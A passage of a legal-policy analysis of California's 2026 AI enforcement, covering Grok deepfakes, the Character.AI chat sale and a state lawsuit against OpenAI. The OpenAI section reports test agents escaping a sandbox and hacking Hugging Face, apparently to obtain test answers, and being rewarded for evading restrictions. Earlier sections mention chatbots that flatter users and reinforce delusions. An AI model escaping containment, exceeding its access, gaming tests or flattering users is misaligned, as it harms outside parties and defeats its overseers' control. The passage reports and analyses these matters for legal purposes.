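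xAI did not answer The Markup's questions about the investigation, and it did not respond when Reuters, in *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*, asked about the letter. It had, however, already restricted the tool. It first limited image editing to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced limits for all users. Since this was two days before the cease-and-desist letter, the letter can't have prompted it, though the growing worldwide backlash probably did.

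Musk said publicly that the people who made illegal images would face consequences. This raises the question from *Emery v. Visa* of when a company is responsible for what others do with its product. Bonta's demands covered "facilitating or aiding and abetting" as well as creating the images, so he did not need to treat xAI as the only wrongdoer. xAI is also in a weaker position than Visa was, because Grok produced the images itself and xAI had promoted a "spicy mode" for explicit content. One analysis that Bonta's office cited found that more than half of 20,000 images Grok generated between Christmas and New Year's showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children.

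As of early December 2026, Bonta's office appears to have announced neither a lawsuit nor an end to the investigation. Two other states, Oregon and Virginia, sued SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, and several related companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026) reports Oregon's accusation that the companies promoted X and Grok as safe. SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

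### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI runs an app where people talk with AI characters, including some that pose as therapists or doctors. Early in 2026 it settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide. On 12 October it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell its assets.

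On 24 November Bonta announced that he had joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general to oppose the sale of Character.AI's assets, which included users' private conversations. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) states that the chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, of which over 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. The buyer would also get IP addresses, location-related data and the internal risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

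Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed one day before Character.AI selected it as the opening bidder, offered $10 million in cash. The proposed contract did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections or restrict what it could do with the data, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose its investment strategy. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

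The coalition argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and those users had written as minors. Bonta added that Character.AI had promised its users not to sell their data and that bankruptcy did not release it from consumer protection law. The states asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

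They got part of this before any ruling. Smirks and Pangs won the consumer platform at the 1 December auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data. The company also denied selling data to a data buyer, saying that Smirks and Pangs would keep the app running and existing users would keep their chats. A Disney affiliate won a license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

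The concession is narrower than the states' demand. A user who confided in a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18 may no longer count as an "under-18 user", so their old chats could go to the buyer. The chats of a child who registered with a false age could also go to the buyer, and adults' conversations about their health would too. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to close the sale around the end of the month.

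### Multistate actions that California did not join

Bonta did not join the 42 attorneys general who wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 9 December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They used "sycophantic" for answers that flatter users or validate their doubts and anger, and "delusional" for answers that are false or misleading, including those in which a chatbot poses as a human. They requested 16 changes, including independent audits, permanent on-screen warnings and recalls of products if a company could not stop their dangerous outputs, and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them.

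California did not sign, and the reason is unclear. The restructuring agreement with OpenAI evidently did not by itself prevent it from signing, because Jennings had obtained similar commitments and signed.

Other states sued OpenAI in 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued first, in June, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits in their own courts. Their main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced users' delusions. They accuse OpenAI of designing the chatbot to build emotional dependence and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

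OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate ChatGPT for Teens, which came out in August. That would help OpenAI argue against an injunction, which concerns future conduct, more than against penalties for past conduct. In October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended.

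Bonta could have brought a similar case. An unfounded promise of safety falls under California's False Advertising Law and the "fraudulent" branch of the Unfair Competition Law, and the September 2025 letter would help him show what OpenAI knew. He does not seem to have publicly explained why he stayed out of the October suits. He may have preferred to use his agreement with OpenAI, or to focus on the company's agents, over which he sued a month later. California's courts will consider ChatGPT's effects on users anyway, because they are already handling more than a dozen private suits against the company.

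### The chatbot bills

In 2025 Bonta also backed AB 1064, a bill to restrict children's access to companion chatbots, as reported in POLITICO Pro's *California AG backs chatbot safety bill on Newsom's desk*. Newsom vetoed it, objecting in a message reproduced in a later California Legislature analysis that it could "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people.

Newsom instead signed a milder bill, SB 243. It requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind minors that they are talking to AI, and to prevent sexually explicit output, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

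Parts of AB 1064 returned the following year in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). OpenAI supported this bill, saying it preserved teenagers' access to AI. According to the California State Senate summary, the law limits advertising to children in chats and lets families sue over certain violations. Companies must also undergo independent audits and submit the findings to the Attorney General, who will oversee a system for reporting incidents. This should give Bonta's office regular evidence about chatbots that it has so far had to request by letter or learn from the news.

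## The lawsuit against OpenAI and the court fights over California's AI laws

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. Nobody seems to have told them to do this, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

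Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, which also described an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI agreed to the investigation voluntarily but limited its scope. The investigators covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. The investigation therefore revealed much less about what OpenAI's managers knew than about how the agents behaved.

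By early September Bonta had announced a formal investigation. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng (2026) reported in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* that Bonta called the matter "a top priority" at a business conference on 30 September and said his office was also looking closely at Anthropic. Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

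On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit parent) and OpenAI Group PBC (its commercial arm) in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law.

### The deception claim

Under the UCL, the state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how safely it tested its models. OpenAI had said that it monitored the models robustly and kept them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent real-world damage. According to the state, the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations'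 resources.

Some of this matches OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's investigation found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behavior behind the incident, because models had in some cases been rewarded after getting around their restrictions. But warning signs that look obvious in August may have been hard to recognize in June, and the state will need documents or witnesses to show that OpenAI knew its assurances were wrong, or at least that the public was likely to misunderstand them.

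OpenAI could also argue that its statements about laboratory security were not sales talk. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had publicly defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories, and the court held that such statements could count as commercial speech under the state's consumer laws even though they described the company's conduct rather than its shoes. OpenAI's assurances seem similar, because a customer who cares whether a supplier runs dangerous experiments may choose a different supplier.

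The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations, as in the Johnson & Johnson case. If a judge counted only 80 incidents at $2,500 each, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. Counting every Californian who read a misleading assurance could bring the total into the billions. The complaint's caption does not list the False Advertising Law, under which the state could have sought a second penalty for each statement.

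### The incidents and the missing documents

The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days and was one of many failures. It says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Loss of control means that an agent acted outside the limits its developer set, not necessarily that it attacked an outsider. OpenAI says most of the cases it has identified were low in severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a blog post summarizing Guardian and BBC reports.

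The state describes several incidents that sound worse. Agents allegedly attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. Others allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company responded to its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this and says it has engaged constructively with the office. The lawsuit gives the state a new way to get the material, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Bonta evidently did not think the regular meetings with OpenAI's managers under their 2025 agreement were enough.

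Bonta has asked the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from practices he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also wants abatement, a court order to remove a public nuisance or pay to correct it.

Boone reported that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem all the major AI laboratories have recognized. Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta did disclose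 similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's.

Being singled out is a weak legal defense, since a prosecutor doesn't have to sue every offender at once. It may help OpenAI more in arguing that it acted reasonably. If every leading laboratory used similar containment and had similar escapes, OpenAI can argue that it met the standard of the time. The state would answer that a whole industry can be careless. The new safeguards could also persuade a judge to order less, though they don't cancel penalties for what OpenAI said before July.

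As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have answered the complaint in court. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they are served.

### Is unsafe AI testing a public nuisance?

A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Traditional examples include a factory fouling a river or a business blocking a public road. Bonta's general advisory mentioned in a single line that nuisance law applies to AI. He now argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on a connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple," he said at a press conference, as quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

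His best precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), brought by a group of California cities and counties. Three companies or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for the inside of homes in the first half of the 20th century, knowing it could poison children. A California appeals court agreed that this had created a public nuisance. The companies were liable because they had promoted a use they knew to be hazardous; selling the paint or failing to warn about it would not have been enough. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for cleaning up homes. The appeals court limited the fund to houses built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

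Oklahoma's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), throwing out a $465 million judgment against the company over its marketing of opioid painkillers. The court reasoned that nuisance law had traditionally dealt with crimes and harmful uses of land. Johnson & Johnson no longer controlled its pills once it had sold them, so it could neither prevent their misuse nor abate the harm. The court also feared that a broader rule would make manufacturers liable for almost any social problem connected with a lawful product, and thought legislators were better placed to make such policy.

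A San Francisco trial judge has to follow published California appeals decisions and may ignore Oklahoma's. But even under Oklahoma's reasoning, California has a decent argument, because OpenAI had not sold anything to a customer who then misused it. The agents were running in OpenAI's own research environment, under its supervision, and it can change how it tests them. In this respect, the case looks more like a traditional nuisance case, such as one over explosives stored carelessly next to a town, than the paint or opioid cases did.

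OpenAI has better arguments about the harm. Lead paint was on the walls of many houses, and children were swallowing it. The attack on Hugging Face is over, mainly affected one company, and caused no reported serious damage. The state's claim that a future incident could put any product that uses a computer at risk is a prediction. California courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but they will want evidence that the danger is real and substantial. That is partly why the other 80 or so incidents matter. If most were trivial, the state's claim becomes much weaker.

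In *ConAgra*, documents showed that the companies understood the danger of lead. To show that OpenAI understood the danger of its models, the state points to the company's years of public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and its decision to remove protections during tests. OpenAI can reply that it removed them to measure the models' abilities, which is the purpose of a safety evaluation, and that it believed the sandbox would contain the models.

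A judge who rules for the state would also need to decide what counts as a safe test. An order to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce, and a precise one would have to set rules on isolation, monitoring and perhaps outside inspection for technology that changes every few months. The nuisance claim will probably survive a motion to dismiss, since *ConAgra* favors the state and courts at that stage assume the allegations are true. It looks harder to prove at trial than the deception claim. The outcome could matter beyond California because the Florida Attorney General is also suing OpenAI for public nuisance, though over ChatGPT's effects on users.

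### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

California already had a law about dangerous AI models when the attack happened. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The maximum penalty is 400 times the UCL's, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

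Yet the complaint's caption lists only the UCL and a nuisance statute, and the state's opening account of its case does not mention SB 53. The terms of SB 53's reporting duty probably explain much of this. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds of incident a developer must report require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and that the episode demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack may have met the first two conditions, but it is much less clear that a hack with limited financial harm and no injuries demonstrated such a risk.

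Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Later that month OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the incident would have fallen under SB 1047, a stricter bill of his that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

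SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own safety framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This resembles Bonta's deception claim, but the framework concerns catastrophic risks, so the state would have to show that OpenAI's broken promises were part of the framework. The UCL has no such requirement. If evidence of an SB 53 violation emerges, the state could try to use it under the UCL's "unlawful" branch.

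Bonta does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53. He had an earlier opportunity in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard, it did poorly in July, because the public learned about the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and the law had apparently not required either company to disclose it.

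### The election-deepfake laws

Bonta is the defendant in other AI cases, because people who challenge a California law in federal court usually sue the official who enforces it. His office then has to defend statutes it did not write.

*Kohls v. Bonta* began in September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who posts satire online as "Mr Reagan", had made a mock campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, disparaged herself. Newsom said such videos should be illegal and soon signed two bills:

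- AB 2839 banned people from distributing materially deceptive election content with malice in the 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. Parody was allowed if it carried a prominent label.
- AB 2655 required large online platforms to block or label such content near elections, and to give users a way to report it.

Kohls argued that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which protects political satire and many false statements about politicians. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025, finding that it restricted speech based on its content and that California had less restrictive options, such as answering false speech with true speech.

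X Corp., which runs Musk's social network, challenged AB 2655 in a separate suit that the court joined to Kohls's. The company also argued that the law violated the First Amendment, but it won on preemption, the rule that a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state law. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Mendez ruled in August 2025 that AB 2655 did that, so he did not need to decide the free-speech question. As of early December 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, does not appear to have overturned either decision.

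The rulings don't affect most of Bonta's consumer work. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for other people's posts, but the OpenAI complaint concerns the company's own tests and assurances. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

### xAI and the training-data law

AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train their systems. The law applies to systems released since January 2022, and the summary must cover 12 categories of information, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. The statute has no penalty of its own, so Bonta would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

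xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and made three constitutional arguments. Forcing it to reveal how it chooses data would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Making it publish the summary would compel speech in breach of the First Amendment. And the law was too vague, xAI added in a later motion, because it did not specify how much detail a developer must give.

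The first and third arguments are in tension. If the law is so vague that a short, general summary might satisfy it, xAI can hardly be certain that it must reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing, which suggests that compliance was at least possible. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. The ruling is preliminary, so xAI could still win with better evidence. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the law.

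### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

Congress could end many of these disputes by preempting state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them. Bonta and 39 other attorneys general objected that it would leave consumers unprotected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the US Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Wiener called the order "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

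The order doesn't repeal SB 53 or AB 2013, because a president cannot displace a state law without authority from Congress. Both laws remain in force unless a court or Congress acts. Barmann reported that a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in November 2026. Bonta holds that state enforcement and federal legislation can both add safeguards.

General consumer law would probably survive all but the broadest federal ban on state AI regulation. The 2025 House text made an exception for generally applicable laws that treat AI like other technology with comparable functions. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws. A ban on false statements, such as the UCL's, fits easily within these exceptions, but SB 53 and AB 2013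 do not because they apply only to AI.

The nuisance claim against OpenAI is harder to classify. Nuisance is among the oldest and most general areas of law, but an order on how OpenAI may test its models would closely resemble regulation of AI development. The US Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which involved a federal statute that barred states from adding their own "requirements" for certain medical devices. The court held that the statute also blocked ordinary negligence claims, because a jury's verdict can impose a requirement as effectively as a regulation can. If Congress used similar wording for AI without a clear exception, Bonta might keep his deception claim but lose the nuisance claim and, with it, the power to seek abatement.
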